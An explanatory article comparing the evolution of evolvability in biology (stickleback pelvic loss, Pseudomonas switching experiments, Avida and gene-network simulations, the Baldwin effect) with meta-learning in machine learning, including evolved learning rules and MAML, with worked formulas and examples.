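# Meta-learning and AI-generating algorithms compared with the evolution of evolvability

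## What evolvability and learning to learn are

Evolvability, a term from evolutionary biology, is the capacity of a lineage to produce heritable variation that selection can use. Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a machine learning approach that uses experience of many tasks to improve how a system learns new ones. Both concern a process of improvement that can itself improve. A population adapts through mutation and selection, but over longer periods its mutation rates and patterns of development also change, which may speed up later adaptation. Similarly, a program can learn a task from data while a second, slower program adjusts how the first one learns.

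AI researchers have a practical reason to care about the parallel. If a system can improve how it improves, the argument goes, its progress should accelerate. The computer scientist Jeff Clune has proposed reaching general AI through algorithms that learn how to produce it. Whether progress does accelerate in such systems depends on what each of the two processes can change.

### Evolvability

Natural selection can only act on variants that exist, so how fast a population adapts depends partly on how often useful variants arise. In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, Wagner and Altenberg (1996) traced the frequency of useful variants to how often the genes behind a trait mutate and how those mutations change the trait. A mutation's effect depends on the genotype-phenotype map, the way differences in genes lead, through development, to differences in bodies and behavior.

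The three-spined stickleback, a small fish, shows both factors in one trait. Marine sticklebacks have a pair of spiny pelvic fins. When the last ice age ended about 10,000 years ago, sticklebacks moved into newly formed lakes and streams, and many of these populations independently lost the fins. The usual explanation is that freshwater has more invertebrate predators, which can grab young fish by the spines. The genetic cause is often the deletion of a short DNA sequence near a gene named *pitx1*. *Molecular mechanisms of morphological evolution*, a summary of work by David Kingsley's group, reports such deletions in 9 of 13 populations with a reduced pelvis and in none of 21 populations with a complete one.

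The missing stretch of DNA is a switch that turns *pitx1* on in the developing pelvis. The gene has other functions elsewhere in the body, and a mutation that disabled the gene itself would disturb those too. Deleting the switch removes the fins and leaves the rest of the fish largely unchanged. The genotype-phenotype map therefore lets a single accidental deletion cause a large change with few side effects.

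The accident is also unusually common because the switch region is full of repeats of the DNA letters T and G. These repeats can twist the double helix into a shape that breaks easily, and cells often lose DNA when they repair the break. Kingsley's laboratory put the sequence into artificial chromosomes in yeast, and the marine version broke 25 to 50 times more often than the version from freshwater fish that had lost their fins (Kratochwil and Meyer, 2019, *Fragile DNA contributes to repeated evolution*). In the laboratory's population models, so many separate losses in so short a time were very unlikely at ordinary mutation rates. Kingsley drew the general lesson in the Stanford press release *Strength in weakness* that the "arrival of the fittest" can matter as much as their survival.

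This doesn't show that selection made the region fragile because fragility speeds up adaptation. Fragile DNA at this spot seems to be a disadvantage for a marine fish that needs its spines, and Kratochwil and Meyer suggest that the repeats may persist because they help to regulate *pitx1*. Since a lineage can be highly evolvable by accident, showing that selection favored evolvability itself takes a different kind of evidence, which biologists have sought mainly in laboratory populations of microbes.

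### How biologists came to study it

The word "evolvability" is older than the research on it. Crother and Murray (2019), in *Early usage and meaning of evolvability*, found it in a 1931 essay by the Scottish naturalist J. Arthur Thomson, who listed it among the nine characteristics of living things. All life is evolvable in that sense, so the word doesn't distinguish one living thing from another. The more useful idea, that some systems are better at evolving than others, owes much to a 1988 chapter by Richard Dawkins.

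Dawkins wrote a program that drew branching figures, called biomorphs, from nine numerical genes. Eight genes set the lines and the ninth set the number of rounds of branching. The user picked one figure, the program produced slightly mutated offspring, and the user picked again. Dawkins later added seven genes, including some for symmetry and for repeated body segments. Dawkins (2015) recalled in *This Is My Vision Of "Life"* that the range of shapes a user could breed then grew dramatically. He took this as a model for rare events in real evolution, such as the appearance of the first segmented animal, that make new kinds of variation possible. He guessed that such events might happen once in 100 million years. The model did not explain how they arise, because Dawkins had added the new genes by hand.

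Even with the original nine genes, some shapes, mostly simple ones, are many orders of magnitude more likely to arise than others. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024) found this in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* by drawing the biomorphs for all 46 million gene combinations within a fixed range. In their simulations, a moderately fit shape that arose often could take over a population before a fitter but rarer one appeared.

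Wagner and Altenberg developed the subject's core theory by drawing on failures in computing. In 1959 Richard Friedberg had tried to evolve working computer programs by random mutation and selection, but the mutations scrambled the programs' behavior and nothing improved. John Koza succeeded in 1992 by exchanging whole branches of a program's logical structure. Both used variation and selection but differed in representation, meaning how the code stored a solution and how mutation could alter it. Wagner and Altenberg concluded that organisms face the same problem, and that biologists had overlooked it because every organism they study comes from a lineage that has already solved it.

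They also distinguished variation from variability, two terms that biologists had used interchangeably. Variation is the set of differences actually present in a population. Variability is the propensity to vary, which exists even if it is never tested, just as a lump of sugar is soluble even if no one dissolves it. Evolvability concerns variability. One feature likely to increase evolvability is modularity, in which each gene mainly affects the parts of the body that serve one function. A mutation can then improve the jaw without harming the eye.

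Wagner and Altenberg examined whether selection can produce such an arrangement. In one of their simulations, which had 100 interacting genes and a population of 200, selection for change in one trait increased the variation that new mutations contributed to it. This increase took about 4,000 generations and was much slower than the change in the trait itself. They also described a more direct route, in which a gene variant that makes good mutations more frequent spreads by being inherited along with the mutations it helps to produce. But sexual reproduction shuffles genes and soon separates the two, so they judged this route effective only without such shuffling.

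Two years later Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart looked for evolvability in how cells and embryos work. *Rethinking Causation in Cancer with Evolutionary Developmental Biology* lists modularity, weak regulatory linkage and exploratory behavior among the properties they emphasized. Weak linkage means that a signal merely triggers a response the receiving cell can already carry out, so a new signal can evolve to trigger the same response with little change to the cell. Blood vessel growth is an example of exploratory behavior. Vessels sprout toward tissue that lacks oxygen, so if a mutation lengthens a leg, the blood supply follows without further mutations.

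Kirschner and Gerhart defined evolvability as the capacity to generate heritable variation in traits, whether or not any of it is useful. Wagner and Altenberg required that some of it be adaptive. Others have used the word for the variation already in a population, and *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* reports that the term has no agreed definition. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, reconcile much of this disagreement by timescale. Existing genetic variation matters most over a few generations, while the evolution of development and of mutation itself matters most over very long periods.

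The short-term version has the advantage of being measurable. One common measure is a trait's heritable variance divided by the square of the trait's average. This gives the expected proportional change per generation under a standard, very strong level of selection. Pélabon and colleagues compiled 1,665 estimates for body form and found a median of 0.23%. At that rate, a trait would double in about 300 generations.

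### Meta-learning

Most of the machine learning systems relevant here are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple connected units, and its weights are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the next. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the network's error, then adjusts all the weights slightly. In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more of them, without being given correct answers.

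Ordinary training fits a network to one task. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs has no particular ability to tell cats from horses, and training a new one may take more pictures than anyone has. Yet both tasks involve finding the animal in the picture and attending to its outline, ears and nose. Meta-learning aims to extract what such tasks share, so that a network can learn the next one from a handful of examples.

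Meta-learning uses two nested loops. The inner loop learns or adapts on one task, or within one lifetime. The slower outer loop changes how the inner loop learns. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) calls whatever the outer loop can modify meta-parameters. These can range from a single number, such as the size of each gradient step, to the starting weights or an entire learning algorithm. The task distribution is the range of tasks on which the outer loop is trained or tested, and how often each occurs.

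Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, set the arrangement out formally. In slightly simplified notation, the outer loop looks for

$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{T \sim p(T)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{T}\big(\theta'_{T}(\varphi),\, X^{\text{test}}_{T}\big)\Big]$$

$\varphi$ (phi) stands for the meta-parameters, and $\varphi^{*}$ for the best choice of them. $T$ is a task drawn from the task distribution $p(T)$. $\theta'_{T}(\varphi)$ is the learner's parameters (for a network, usually its weights) after the inner loop, which is a limited amount of learning on task $T$ governed by $\varphi$. $X^{\text{test}}_{T}$ is data from the same task that the inner loop did not use, and $\mathcal{L}_{T}$ is the loss, a number that grows with the learner's errors on that data. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, in effect an average over tasks weighted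 by how often they occur, and "arg min" means the value of $\varphi$ that makes this average smallest. The best meta-parameters are therefore those that leave the learner with the lowest expected loss after it has learned.

The last clause separates this from ordinary training. The outer loop favors a setting of $\varphi$ from which learning goes well, rather than one that performs well at the start. In practice, a computer samples some tasks, runs the inner loop on each, measures the losses, adjusts $\varphi$ slightly and repeats. This procedure is called meta-training. Afterward, researchers freeze $\varphi$ and test the learner on new tasks.

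An example from Binz and colleagues shows what the outer loop can learn. A biologist has measured three insects of a new species, at 16, 12 and 15 centimeters, and wants to predict the length of the next. Their average is 14.3. Suppose average lengths across all insect species cluster around 10 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 3, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2. The best estimate is then about 13.8, because the specimens' large size is partly due to chance. Binz and colleagues trained a network on many simulated species without giving it this formula, and its predictions closely matched the optimal ones. It had learned how far to trust a small sample. That lesson depends on the task distribution, however. On a planet where species averages clustered around 30 centimeters, with the same spreads, the same correction would still pull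 estimates toward 10, making every estimate from three specimens about 2.6 centimeters lower than the best one.

The idea of training the learning process goes back to the late 1980s. In his 1987 thesis, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed applying evolutionary search to the programs that carry out evolutionary search, then to the programs that improve those, and so on with no fixed top level. Around 1990, Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier wrote a formula for how a connection between two artificial neurons should change, given information available at that connection, and let an optimizer set some of the formula's coefficients. Their optimizer stayed as they designed it, whereas Schmidhuber's scheme could also improve its own methods of improvement. Approaches in the field still differ in this way.

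### What "faster" can mean

The claim that improving the improver makes progress accelerate conflates three outcomes. The weakest is a one-off gain in performance, after which progress continues at its old pace or stops. The second is a faster but constant rate, where every later task takes, say, half as long as it would have before. The third is a rate that keeps rising, and only this is acceleration in the sense the argument requires.

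The stickleback's fragile DNA gives a gain of the first kind. The deletion that removes the fins also removes the repeats that made the region fragile, so once a population has lost its fins this way, the region no longer changes as quickly.

A more general case comes from Wagner (2023), in *Evolvability-enhancing mutations in the fitness landscapes of an RNA and a protein*. Andreas Wagner searched for single mutations that improve the prospects of whatever mutation comes next. A mutation qualifies if

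$$\bar{w}(n_{m}) - w(m) \;>\; \bar{w}(n_{wt}) - w(wt)$$

where $w(wt)$ is the fitness of the original molecule, $w(m)$ is the fitness of the mutant, and each $\bar{w}$ is the average fitness of all the variants one further mutation away. Subtracting each molecule's own fitness matters, because otherwise any beneficial mutation would seem to improve the ones after it. In measurements of 7,882 variants of a bacterial protein, 0.39% of mutations were both beneficial and evolvability-enhancing by this test. They raised the share of next mutations that were beneficial from 20.6% to 36.3%. In 10,000 simulated runs of evolution, those that had hit on at least one such mutation were fitter after three steps. By the fourth step, however, the median run had already reached 94% of the highest possible fitness. Better odds of improvement were worth a head start, and then there was little left to improve.

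The two-loop formula, as it stands, gives at most a faster but constant rate of learning. Once meta-training ends, $\varphi$ stays fixed, and it helps with a new task to the extent that the task resembles the old ones. Running the outer loop for longer may find a better $\varphi$, but nothing in the formula speeds up the outer loop itself.

The rate of progress can keep rising only if the outer loop's products speed up the outer loop faster than new improvements become harder to find. Suppose each redesign of a system doubles the speed at which it can search for the next one, and the first redesign takes eight weeks. If every redesign takes the same amount of searching, the next three take four weeks, two weeks and one week, and progress keeps accelerating. If each takes four times as much searching as the last, the next three take 16, 32 and 64 weeks, so progress slows even though each redesign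 still doubles the search speed.

The calculation should also include the computing used by the outer loop. If a learning procedure halves the computing needed for each task, but finding it took as much computing as 1,000 tasks done the old way, it saves computing overall only after the 2,000th task.

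## Bacteria and simulated organisms that evolved to adapt faster

### A gene that became easy to mutate

The most direct evidence that selection can favor evolvability comes from a three-year experiment on the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025) forced lineages of the bacterium to evolve back and forth between two forms. One form overproduces cellulose, which holds the cells together in a mat on the surface of the liquid they grow in. The other makes no cellulose and colonizes mats the first has built.

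The researchers grew mat-forming bacteria in a small unshaken vessel for six days, then spread a sample on a plate and looked for colonies that had stopped making cellulose. They used one such colony to start a fresh vessel, and three days later looked for colonies that had begun making cellulose again. Because every vessel started from a single colony, each switch in cellulose production needed a new mutation.

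The experiment used four populations of eight lineages each. When a lineage failed to produce the required form, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. This added a second level of selection. Within a vessel, selection favored the cells that grew best at the time, and the ability to switch forms later gave a cell no advantage. Among lineages, that ability determined which ones survived and multiplied. Without the replacements, all four populations would have died out early.

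One population died out at the 48th switch. In two others, the winning lineages had lost a gene for DNA repair, which raised mutation rates across the genome about 300-fold in one and 350-fold in the other. The fourth kept its ordinary overall mutation rate, but a single gene, *pflu0185*, became extremely mutable. Its protein breaks down a signaling molecule that turns on cellulose production, so a mutation that disables the gene creates a mat-former, and a mutation that repairs the gene reverses the change.

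The sequence GGTGCCCGGTG near the start of the gene contains GGTG twice. The two DNA strands sometimes separate there and rejoin at the wrong GGTG, and the cell then copies an extra GGTGCCC into the gene. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so seven extra letters garble everything after them and the protein stops working. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene, and so does gaining two more, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. Each added copy also gives the strands another place to misalign, so the sequence mutates faster as it grows. The first extra copy raised the rate of such errors in the gene about 150-fold, and five extra copies raised it to more than 10,000 times the ancestral rate.

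Lineages that inherited the first extra copy were about five times more likely to survive the next switch than lineages that inherited any other mutation. Changes in the repeat eventually caused 186 of the population's 520 switches, and the share of lineages dying at each switch fell from 26% to 10%.

The repeat became likely to expand only after a long series of other mutations. By the 41st switch, the gene had accumulated 24 of them, each of which had caused one switch. Some weakened the protein, and later ones compensated by increasing how often the cell transcribed the gene (the first step in making a protein), eventually to 30 times the ancestor's rate. Frequent transcription makes DNA more error-prone, so mutations that were each immediately beneficial also made the repeat more likely to expand.

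Cells that switched early also had the rest of the six days to adapt in other ways. This probably explains why 21% of the switches from mat-former to non-producer that the repeat caused came with another mutation elsewhere in the genome, compared with 6% of those with other causes. At least some of these extra mutations were useful, since two of them together raised the fitness of mat-formers by about 40%. The gene itself, however, only speeds up switching between two forms that the lineage had already taken dozens of times.

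### Simulations with changing goals

Computer simulations had suggested some years earlier that changing environments could have this sort of effect. In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved logic circuits, networks of simple on-off components, and switched every 20 generations between two goals that shared parts. One goal was to report whether exactly one of inputs *x* and *y* was on and exactly one of *w* and *z* was on. The other replaced the "and" between the two halves with "or". They called this modularly varying goals.

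Under a constant goal, evolution usually produced compact, tangled circuits. When the goal varied, it produced circuits with a separate module for each half of the problem and a third module that combined them. A few mutations could rewire these circuits when the goal changed. Populations also reached a perfect solution sooner under varying goals. *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (Kashtan, Noor and Alon, 2007) examined this speedup in detail. For the logic circuits, the speedup grew roughly as the 0.7th power of the time evolution took under a constant goal. If one goal took ten times as long as another under constant conditions, its speedup was therefore about five times as large, and it took only about twice as long when goals varied. This relation compares hard problems with easy ones, so it doesn't mean that a given population adapted faster and faster.

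Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, explained the speedup with a system small enough to solve by hand. An organism turns two input numbers into two outputs, and its first output is $a_{11}v_1 + a_{12}v_2$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the inputs and $a_{11}$ and $a_{12}$ can evolve. The first goal is to turn the inputs (1, 1) into the outputs (1, 1), and the second is to turn (1, −1) into (1, −1). For the first output, these goals require

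$$a_{11} + a_{12} = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_{11} - a_{12} = 1.$$

Either equation alone has infinitely many solutions, which form a line. Larger numbers slightly reduce fitness, in proportion to the sum of their squares, so under the first goal alone the best solution is $a_{11} = a_{12} = 1/2$. This solution is not modular, because the first output depends on both inputs. It is also slow to evolve, since fitness hardly changes along the line. When the goals alternate, the population quickly evolves toward the current goal's line, and the two lines cross only at $a_{11} = 1$, $a_{12} = 0$. In this modular solution, the first output depends only on the first input.

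The effect has limits in the same model. Once the goals stop varying, the population slowly returns to the tangled solution, which carries a smaller fitness penalty. If the goals are random and share no structure, their solution lines usually don't cross in larger versions of the model, and the population ends up good at neither. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) found that organisms evolved under modularly varying goals also adapted well to new goals if these were related to the old ones. Their genomes had positions where one small mutation changed one module a great deal and left the others nearly unchanged, much like the weak linkage that Kirschner and Gerhart had described in cells.

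*Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues, 2024) separated preparation for familiar conditions from preparation for new ones. The researchers used Avida, a virtual world in which self-copying computer programs compete for space and processing time. Each program was 100 instructions long. The environment alternated between two states, each of which rewarded logical tasks that the other penalized. After about 30,000 generations, the researchers took the most common program from each population, made every possible version with one or two changed instructions (more than three million per program), and counted how many were perfectly suited to the opposite environment.

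| Environment during evolution | Median number of mutants suited to the opposite state |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Changing at random about every 30 generations | 16 |
| Alternating about every 300 generations | 4,556 |
| Alternating about every 30 generations | 45,802.5 |

In the last case, about 1.5% of mutants suited the other environment. These populations had settled near boundaries between the two ways of life, where a single mutation could often switch a program from one to the other.

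In other runs the mutation rate could evolve too. It started at one error per 1,000 copied instructions and hardly changed when the environment alternated every 30 generations, but fell more than 100-fold in a constant environment. Kumawat and colleagues then moved the evolved programs to a world with 127 new tasks. Programs from the runs with a fixed mutation rate all did about equally well, whatever their history, so the genome arrangements that had helped in the old environments by producing many suitable mutants gave no advantage on the new tasks. When the rate could evolve, programs from the alternating environment acquired about 42 tasks, compared with 30 for the original ancestor. Giving the evolved mutation rates to the fixed-rate programs reproduced the differences, which shows that the mutation rate was responsible for them.

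These programs reproduce asexually and can't sense their surroundings. The rewards also ruled out generalists that would do well in both states, which may otherwise have been the better solution.

### Evolution as a form of learning

Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in 2016 that learning theory explains how selection, which responds only to present benefits, can prepare a lineage for environments it has never met. (Leslie Valiant had earlier treated evolution mathematically as a restricted kind of learning.) A learning system also has no access to future cases, but it does well on new cases when they share some structure with old ones and it has learned that structure.

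The argument rests on a mathematical result about gene regulatory networks, in which genes raise or lower one another's activity. When selection acts on mutations that alter the strength of the connections between genes, those connections change in the same way as the connections in a simple neural network that learns by association. Traits that were repeatedly useful together become linked in development, so later mutations tend to change them together. In this account, the inner loop is the fairly rapid evolution of the genes' starting activity, and the outer loop is the slower evolution of the connections between them.

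Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, tested whether such a network could find better solutions as well as find them sooner. (Jeff Clune, who proposed AI-generating algorithms, is a coauthor, as is Günter Wagner of Wagner and Altenberg.) They simulated 100 genes and a fitness function with many local peaks, combinations of traits that no small change could improve. The population climbed to a peak 1,600 times, with its starting gene activities scrambled before each new climb, while the connections slowly evolved. Evolution from 1,000 random starting points reached the highest peak every time with the fully evolved connections and never did without connections. The evolved connections reflected what many mediocre peaks had in common, and these shared features led toward the best peak. The tests used the same fitness function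 the network had evolved on, so they do not show how it would do on a different one.

Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, studied a harder case in which some targets never appeared during evolution. Their organisms had 16 traits, each positive or negative, in four modules of four. They pictured each organism as an insect whose modules determined whether it had features such as antennae or front wings. Each module had two useful settings, opposite in every trait, which gives eight well-formed insects if each pattern and its exact opposite count as one. Only three of the eight served as targets, one after another, and the researchers asked whether the population's development would come to favor all eight.

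The result depended on how fast the targets changed. When they alternated every two generations, development settled on a single compromise that matched none of them. When each lasted four million generations, development produced only the first. At an intermediate pace of 40,000 generations, random starting activities usually developed into one of the three past targets and occasionally into one of three new insects from the same family, but no pace produced all eight members of that family.

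The population was overfitting, which in machine learning means fitting the quirks of the training examples at the expense of new cases. A simplified calculation shows where the quirks come from. Write $s_i^{(k)}$ for the value of trait $i$ in target $k$, either +1 or −1, and suppose that the connection between traits $i$ and $j$ settles at the average of their product over the three targets:

$$b_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(s_i^{(1)}s_j^{(1)} + s_i^{(2)}s_j^{(2)} + s_i^{(3)}s_j^{(3)}\right)$$

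Two traits in the same module have the same relation in every target, so their connection is 1 or −1. Traits in different modules are unrelated, and their products average zero over all eight insects. But the average of three values of +1 or −1 is always at least one third away from zero, so three targets always leave false connections between modules. These connections make development favor the combinations found in those three targets.

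A biological penalty on connections can remove the false ones. Suppose the penalty subtracts a fixed amount, say 0.4, from the strength of every connection. The true connections fall from 1 to 0.6, and the false ones, which start at one third, disappear. A penalty that shrinks every connection in proportion weakens the false ones but doesn't remove them. In machine learning, these two methods are called L1 and L2 regularization. In the full simulations, the L1 penalty led to development that produced all eight insects, and the L2 penalty gave a partial improvement. Adding random noise to the targets, another standard remedy for overfitting, only delayed it. Populations evolved under any of the three methods adapted faster to the eight targets than a control population.

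The population overfitted when the penalty on connections was too weak, and learned nothing when the penalty was so strong that it removed the true connections along with the false ones. Kouvaris and colleagues ran their main comparisons at the most favorable settings, so the results show that evolution can generalize in this way, but give little evidence of how often natural conditions would allow it.

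### Whether evolvability is mostly a by-product

Biologists such as Michael Lynch and Paul Sniegowski have doubted that selection often favors evolvability itself. A mutation that would improve adaptation in the distant future usually brings no benefit now and may reduce fitness, so chance or selection can remove it before it helps. Competition among lineages could in principle favor such a mutation, but that competition is slow and normally much weaker than competition among individuals. On this view, the differences in evolvability among lineages are mostly side effects of something else.

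Simulations give this view some support. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) selected networks for good performance and few or short connections, with no reward for adapting quickly. These networks became more modular and more evolvable than networks selected for performance alone. In the insect model, too, the pressure that produced the best generalization was an immediate fitness penalty.

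The *Pseudomonas* experiment answers part of the objection. Each mutation that prepared *pflu0185* also produced the form needed at the time, so the lineage did not have to carry the mutations as a burden until they became useful. *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second-order selection* (Wagner, 2022) had proposed direct benefits of this kind as a general route to evolvability, but noted that there was little experimental evidence. The repeat then spread because lineages that had it survived more switches, which is selection for evolvability in the strict sense.

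It is unclear from this experiment how often this happens in nature. Barnett and colleagues call their setup contrived. They strictly enforced the death of lineages, repeated the same two challenges many times, and reduced every lineage to one colony at each step. Even so, only one population in four evolved the mutable gene. The best natural parallel is in disease-causing bacteria, many of which have similar repeats in genes for molecules that the immune system encounters. These bacteria face recurring immune attacks, and a new infection often starts from a few cells, so their conditions are fairly similar to the experiment's.

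A long-term laboratory experiment with *E. coli*, in which nobody replaced failed lineages, also provides some evidence. Akst reported in *Evolvability, observed* that the strains that eventually won were those with the most potential for further adaptation. However, all of these bacteria reproduce asexually, so they avoid the gene shuffling that Wagner and Altenberg saw as an obstacle in sexual species.

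### Whether the gains last

Richard Lenski started the long-term experiment, in which his group grew 12 populations of *E. coli* for tens of thousands of generations under constant conditions. Six of the populations evolved defects in DNA repair that raised their rate of single-letter mutations about 100-fold. Such defects can spread because they are inherited along with the useful mutations they cause. According to *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, most of these lineages later evolved lower rates by reversing the original mutation or compensating for it. A high mutation rate also produces harmful mutations, and the Avida populations in constant environments lost their high rates too.

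Adaptation does not seem to have kept accelerating either. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* reports continued improvement between generations 40,000 and 60,000, but with diminishing returns, where a useful mutation helps less in a bacterium that is already fit. The typical spread in fitness among the populations studied was about 5%, or 3% without the mutators, so a hundredfold difference in mutation rate had made only a modest difference to fitness. The least fit population without a raised mutation rate improved less than any other over those 20,000 generations, even though diminishing returns should help less fit populations catch up. It may have evolved into a genetic state with few improvements within reach.

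A population can also run short of useful mutations of the types it produces most often. Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, describe *E. coli* strains that Deepa Agashe's group engineered to differ in which types of mutation they produce most often. Strains biased toward normally rare types had access to a wider range of useful mutations, while those in which the usual bias was strengthened had up to ten times fewer.

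The repeat in *pflu0185* looks like a better candidate for acceleration, because each extra copy makes further copies more likely. But in the main experiment, every lineage that had expanded the repeat sometimes returned to a single copy. Each vessel held so many cells for so many days that a moderate mutation rate was usually enough to produce the next form, and an extreme rate added little. The researchers then took bacteria with one extra copy, cut the population size 30-fold and required a switch every 24 hours. Lineages that made the first switch by losing the extra copy all died at the next one. Ten switches later, the survivors had eight extra copies on average, and some had 16.

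## Artificial evolution of networks that learn

Bacteria such as *Pseudomonas* adapt to a new challenge largely through mutation. Animals can also adapt within a lifetime by learning, but their offspring do not inherit what they learned. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin argued that learning can still steer evolution. If an animal has only part of an instinct but learns the rest, it survives and passes on the inherited part. Learning takes time and involves mistakes, so selection then favors descendants that have less to learn, and an instinct may eventually replace the learned behavior. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. As in meta-learning, there are two loops, here with learning as the inner loop and evolution as the outer one.

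### How learning can guide evolution

*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) presented the first computer model of the effect. Each simulated organism had a small neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene could set its connection correctly, set it incorrectly, or leave it to learning (written as "?"). A network was useful only if all 20 connections were correct, and 19 were no better than none. Without learning, evolution therefore had to find the one correct combination among 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576.

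An organism with learnable genes made up to 1,000 random guesses at their settings and stopped when it hit the right one. Its fitness was

$$F = 1 + \frac{19\,(1000 - i)}{1000}$$

where $i$ is the number of guesses it needed, or 1,000 if it never succeeded. An organism born with the right network scored 20, one that found it on guess 400 scored 12.4, and one with any incorrect gene scored 1.

Learning lets selection favor partial solutions. An organism with ten correct and ten learnable genes has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success on each guess, and a 62% chance of succeeding within 1,000 guesses. If one more gene is correct, leaving nine to learn, the chance rises to 86%. Without learning, an organism with 11 correct genes is no fitter than one with ten.

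In the starting population of 1,000, a quarter of the genes were correct, a quarter incorrect and half learnable, so only about three organisms had no incorrect genes. Within 50 generations the incorrect genes had nearly vanished. Average fitness reached about 11.6, according to Turney's *How to Shift Bias*. Without learning, it would have stayed near 1, because 50 generations produce only 50,000 organisms and there are a million possible gene combinations.

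But about 45% of the genes were still learnable at that point. An organism with five learnable genes needs 32 guesses on average and scores about 19.4, so being born with the answer gives little advantage. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, objected that the original runs showed only that selection favors learning, not that instinct replaces it. They repeated the simulation many times and followed each run until the outcome was certain. The fully correct genome took over in 16.7% of runs with learning, compared with an estimated chance of about one in 10 million without it. So the effect does occur in this model, but most runs with learning ended with at least one position where every organism had a learnable or incorrect gene, and the model had no mutation to restore the correct one.

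The benefit also depends on the starting population. If about half the genes are already correct and few are learnable, evolution without learning has a fair chance of success, and learning lowers that chance. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, called the apparent speedup an illusion for related reasons. Hinton and Nowlan expected learning to help only where evolution would otherwise have no gradual path.

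Too much learning also hinders evolution. In Fontanari and Santos's runs, the best limit was roughly 250 guesses, because with many more, learners do almost as well as organisms born with the answer. Keesing and Stork, in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, likewise found that pattern-recognition networks evolved fastest with an intermediate amount of learning. But when Fontanari and Santos let the limit evolve, selection favored individuals with high limits, although an intermediate limit would have given the population a better chance of reaching the fully correct genome.

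### Evolving the learning rule

Hinton and Nowlan's organisms all learned by random guessing. Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, let evolution design the learning method instead. The networks had two to seven inputs connected directly to a single output, and their weights started at random values. A genome of 35 bits encoded a formula for changing each weight after each example:

$$\Delta w = k_0\,(k_1 w + k_2 a + k_3 o + k_4 t + k_5 wa + k_6 wo + k_7 wt + k_8 ao + k_9 at + k_{10} ot)$$

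Here $w$ is the current weight, $a$ the input's activity, $o$ the network's output and $t$ the correct output. Five bits set the overall scale $k_0$, and three bits set each of the other coefficients to 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4.

Engineers already had a good rule for such networks, the delta rule. This encoding produces it when, for example, $k_0$ is 4, $k_8$ is −2, $k_9$ is 2 and the rest are zero, which reduces the formula to $\Delta w = 8a(t - o)$. The rule strengthens the connections from active inputs if the output is too low, weakens them if it is too high, and leaves them unchanged if it is correct.

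Chalmers started with 40 random genomes, each encoding a learning rule. To measure a genome's fitness, he used its rule to train networks on 20 tasks, with ten passes through each task's examples, and then scored their performance on a scale where 50% was chance and 100% was perfect. Fitter genomes left more copies, which swapped segments and mutated. After 1,000 generations the best rules averaged 92.3%, and in about a fifth of runs the best rule was the delta rule.

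This was more than luck. Counting the combinations of bits shows that about one genome in 1.5 million encodes some version of the delta rule, so 40,000 random genomes, the number a run produced, would contain one less than 3% of the time. But the search was narrow, because Chalmers had chosen a formula he knew could express a good rule. He noted that choosing a formula for an unknown learning method would be much harder.

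He also tested whether the evolved rules generalized to ten tasks not used in their evolution. Rules evolved on a single task scored 89.7% on it and 53% on the new ones, barely above chance. Such a rule mostly pushes the weights toward the answer to one problem, so the knowledge is in the genome and the network learns little from its examples. When rules evolved on about ten tasks, the gap nearly closed, and with 20 they scored 91.9% on new tasks. All the tasks came from one pool of 30 simple problems, each solvable by a weighted sum of the inputs, so the result is weak evidence of how many tasks a harder domain would need.

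### Evolving the starting point

The outer loop can also leave the learning rule alone and choose the weights from which learning starts. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, looks for starting weights from which one or a few steps of gradient descent on a small amount of data give good performance on a new task. It finds them by a second, outer gradient descent, which calculates how a change in the starting weights would change the loss after those steps. The meta-parameters in the two-loop formula are then the starting weights, $\theta$. With one inner step, the weights after learning on task $T$ are

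$$\theta'_T = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_T(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_T(\theta)$ the gradient, the direction in which the loss on the task rises fastest.

A network with a single weight illustrates how MAML differs from ordinary training. Suppose the loss is $(\theta - 1)^2$ on task A and $4\theta^2$ on task B, so the best weights are 1 and 0. With a step size of 0.1, one gradient step covers 20% of the distance to the best weight on task A and 80% on task B. Ordinary training on both tasks settles at 0.2, with an average loss of 0.40. MAML settles at 0.8, closer to the best weight for task A, because the inner loop learns task A more slowly. The average loss there is 1.30, but after one step of learning on each task it falls to 0.06, compared with 0.21 from the ordinary starting point.

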